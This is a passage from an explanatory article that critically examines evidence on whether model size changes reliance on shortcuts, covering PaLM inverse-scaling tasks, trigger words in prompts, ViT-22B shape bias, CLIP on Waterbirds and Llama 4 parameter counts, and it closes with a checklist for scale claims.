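The same problem affects other tasks. Wei and colleagues classify six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped for PaLM. On three of those six, accuracy rises with each increase in size among the models that processed 780 billion tokens, so the initial fall depends entirely on the smallest model, which is not in that group. One of the three is Modus Tollens, a formal logic test. The smallest model scored 100% on it and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0%, but the right answer to every question is "yes", so a slight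 preference for one word can produce either score. On Redefine, which gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, accuracy fell with each increase in size, from 64.7% to 44.1%, even among models with equal token counts.

McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 got every Hindsight Neglect question right, after accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. This shows that a language model can do the task, but not that size was responsible, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, and McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether the version they tested had been further trained on human preferences.

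Many models of 2025 and 2026 reason in writing before they answer, so the last column of the table is a better guide to them than the results from the original prompt. Accuracy in that column never falls as models get larger. But the prize tasks have been public for years, and newer models may have trained on them, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about shortcuts in general.

### Trigger words in the prompt

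Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts that each contained four labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews. They added a meaningless trigger to the examples with one label, then to test examples with a different label, and measured how far accuracy fell. A model that had learned to associate the trigger with positive reviews would label a negative review containing it positive.

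They conclude that larger models use such shortcuts more. In their most dramatic comparison, a trigger word lowered accuracy by an average of 1 point for GPT-2 base and 34 points for GPT-2 large. But the base model's accuracy without any trigger was between 50% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. It had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of size.

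The OPT models could do the tasks, and if McKenzie and colleagues' estimate is right, each was trained on 180 billion tokens. The table gives Tang and colleagues' scores, averaged over their four tests.

| OPT model | No trigger | With trigger word | Drop | With trigger sentence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 75.3% | 8.8 | 54.5% | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 5.4 | 51.9% | 30.9 |
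| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 9.4 | 57.3% | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 18.9 | 57.1% | 32.9 |

With the trigger sentence, the drop is about 30 points at every size, and the largest model is still slightly more accurate than the two smallest. With the trigger word, the 13-billion-parameter model does clearly worse than the other three, which show no trend by size. The claim that reliance grows with size therefore depends heavily on one model and one kind of trigger.

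Like the GPT-3 series in the prize, the OPT comparison uses models trained on equal data. Its weakness is that it covers few models, with a single training run at each size. Tang and colleagues reduced the noise from prompt choice by averaging over the ten prompts that worked best on validation data. They also checked that the triggers hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test examples, so the drops mostly reflect the shortcut.

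More recent evidence points the same way for one kind of shortcut. Kukreja and colleagues found in 2026 that larger models copied random words from the prompt more. They tested more model sizes than Tang and colleagues did, but measured changes in a model's scores rather than the number of wrong answers. The models are older than the experiments, so neither study shows how large models released in 2025 or 2026 respond to trigger words.

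### Shape bias in ViT-22B

Texture can act as a shortcut in photographs, since fur or feathers often identify an animal without its outline. Researchers test for this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is

$$\frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}.$$

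The shape bias calculation leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If 100 pictures show a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, a network that answers "cat" for 75 and "elephant" for 25 has a shape bias of 75%. So does one that answers "cat" for 30, "elephant" for 10 and something else for the other 60.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, the highest recorded for an image model up to then. People score 96%, and most image models score 20 to 30%. The 87% is for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet with images 384 pixels wide.

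Size is only one of the differences between ViT-22B and a typical image model. ViT-22B trained on about 4 billion pictures with 30,000 possible labels, roughly 3,000 times as many pictures as standard ImageNet contains. Djolonga and colleagues also changed the transformer's design to keep training stable, for example by normalising some of the numbers the network uses to compare patches. The headline comparison with other models therefore can't settle any of the four questions about size.

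A network's design can change its shape bias a great deal. Many image networks scan a picture through small square windows called kernels. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that RepLKNet, a network with kernels up to 31 pixels wide, had a much higher shape bias than a Swin Transformer with a similar layout. A version of RepLKNet with 3-pixel kernels scored about the same as a ResNet-152. Vision transformers such as ViT-22B can compare patches across the whole picture, which may account for part of their shape bias.

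A better comparison for ViT-22B would be ViT-e, which has 3.9 billion parameters and was trained on the same image collection. Djolonga and colleagues compare the two on other tests, with the pretrained weights frozen and a simple classifier on top. ViT-22B scored 89.5% on ImageNet, against 89.3% for ViT-e, and 74.3% against 71.5% on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Both scored 94.3% on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Apart from the changes in design, these are close to equal-data comparisons. A shape-bias score for ViT-e would give ViT-22B's 87% a similar baseline.

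They also compare ViT-e with ViT-L on judging distances in street scenes, and credit the difference to ViT-e's larger training set. But ViT-L is also a smaller network, with layers 1,024 units wide against ViT-e's 1,792, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of size.

Larger image models do not always have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that shape bias fell significantly from the 5-billion-parameter EVA02 CLIP model to the 8-billion-parameter one, while accuracy improved. The result for ViT-22B is therefore not a general rule, but this comparison doesn't show that size lowers shape bias either, because the two models were trained separately.

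Djolonga and colleagues found mixed results for social shortcuts too. They trained simple classifiers on top of five sizes of network to predict whether people in CelebA were smiling or attractive, both of which correlate with gender in the data. Scale did not change the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, which followed the difference in the data. The gap in accuracy between men and women was narrower with ViT-22B than with the smaller networks.

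### Four hundred million pairs against 12 million

In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds without fine-tuning. They compared OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, with their own CLIPpy, trained on 12 million, and with a plain CLIP model they trained themselves.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
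|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| CLIPpy, 12 million | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Ranasinghe and colleagues' plain CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |

When the background conflicted with the bird, OpenAI's model lost 18 points on waterbirds and 9 on landbirds, while CLIPpy lost 2 and 4 points. Ranasinghe and colleagues point out that CLIPpy did better with less than a thirtieth of the data.

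Both models use the same ViT-B/16 image network, so this comparison does not test the effect of parameter count. It does not isolate data quantity either, because the models also differ in other ways. CLIPpy summarises a picture by taking the strongest response at any position, whereas CLIP uses a special summary token. CLIPpy's image network also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and its text network started from a pretrained sentence model. CLIPpy was designed to tell where objects are, and the small background gap is evidence that these changes work.

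The plain CLIP gives better evidence about the effect of data, and it suggests the opposite. It drops by about 32 points for each kind of bird, far more than OpenAI's model. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained plain CLIP models on 12 million and on 134 million pairs, and it is unclear which one this is. Either way, it was trained on less data than OpenAI's model and relied more on the background. The pictures and text network also differed, so this isn't a controlled test of data quantity.

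CLIPpy has smaller drops but is also less accurate in three of the four groups. Its worst-group accuracy is 74.9%, about 5 points above the 70.1% of OpenAI's model. Later comparisons, such as the CounterAnimal grid and the 2026 survey by Sarridis and colleagues, provide little evidence that more data strengthens reliance on backgrounds.

### Released families and the meaning of "parameters"

A developer may release a small and a large model under one name even though they differ in more than size, as Meta did with Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active parameter count includes only the weights that one token uses. Meta's model card gives the figures in the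 first four rows below, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

| | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Experts per layer | 16 | 128 |
| Training tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion |
| Compute, as 6 × active parameters × tokens | about 4.1 × 10²⁴ | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
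| Tokens per expert, if spread evenly | about 2.5 trillion | about 0.17 trillion |

Maverick has 3.7 times as many total parameters as Scout and the same number of active parameters, but it was trained with about half the compute and on about half as much text. Each of its experts processed perhaps a fifteenth as many tokens as each of Scout's. If the examples that contradict a shortcut are rare, each of Maverick's experts would have had far fewer of them to learn from, although the weights shared by all tokens would have been trained on all of them.

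Meta also trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, so Maverick may have inherited some of Behemoth's shortcuts or its ability to avoid them. If Maverick relied on shortcuts less than Scout, the reason could be its extra experts, its training on Behemoth's outputs, or the different training text.

Fine-tuning can also change the trend with size. McKenzie and colleagues tested GPT-3 and Anthropic's models before and after fine-tuning on human-rated outputs or preferences. On Resisting Correction, where a model must repeat a sentence without fixing its typing errors, performance declined more steeply with size in the fine-tuned versions. Comparing a small pretrained model with a large fine-tuned one would therefore mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of size.

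### Closed models

Outsiders can test closed models on shortcuts, for example by measuring flip rates, and a customer can use the results to choose between two models. But outsiders can't determine whether parameters caused the difference without knowing the parameter counts, which developers of the leading closed models usually don't publish. Without the number of training tokens, outsiders also can't tell which of the four questions a comparison addresses.

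When the training corpus is secret, researchers can't check how often a shortcut holds in the text, so they can't tell a model that ignores the shortcut from one that rarely encountered it. They also can't rule out that the test was in the training data.

Prices and product names are poor substitutes for parameter counts. A cheap model might be small, or it might have as many total parameters as an expensive one but fewer active ones. Developers can also change a model's post-training between versions without changing its size.

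### What a scale claim should report

A claim that larger models rely more, or less, on shortcuts can be tested if it comes with the following facts about each model compared.

| Fact | An example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | Scout and Maverick differ in one and match in the other |
| Number of different training examples, and of passes over them | PaLM's smallest model processed a twentieth as many tokens as the others |
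| Sources of the data and their proportions | OpenAI's CLIP and CLIPpy learned from different collections |
| Changes to the design, image size or training settings | Kernel width alone can change shape bias |
| Starting weights, teacher models and post-training | CLIPpy started from pretrained networks |
| The exact prompt, and whether the model reasons before answering | PaLM's U shape disappears with written reasoning |
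| Accuracy with and without the shortcut, next to the score for guessing | GPT-2 base had almost nothing to lose |
| Number of training runs at each size | One OPT model accounts for most of the trend with trigger words |
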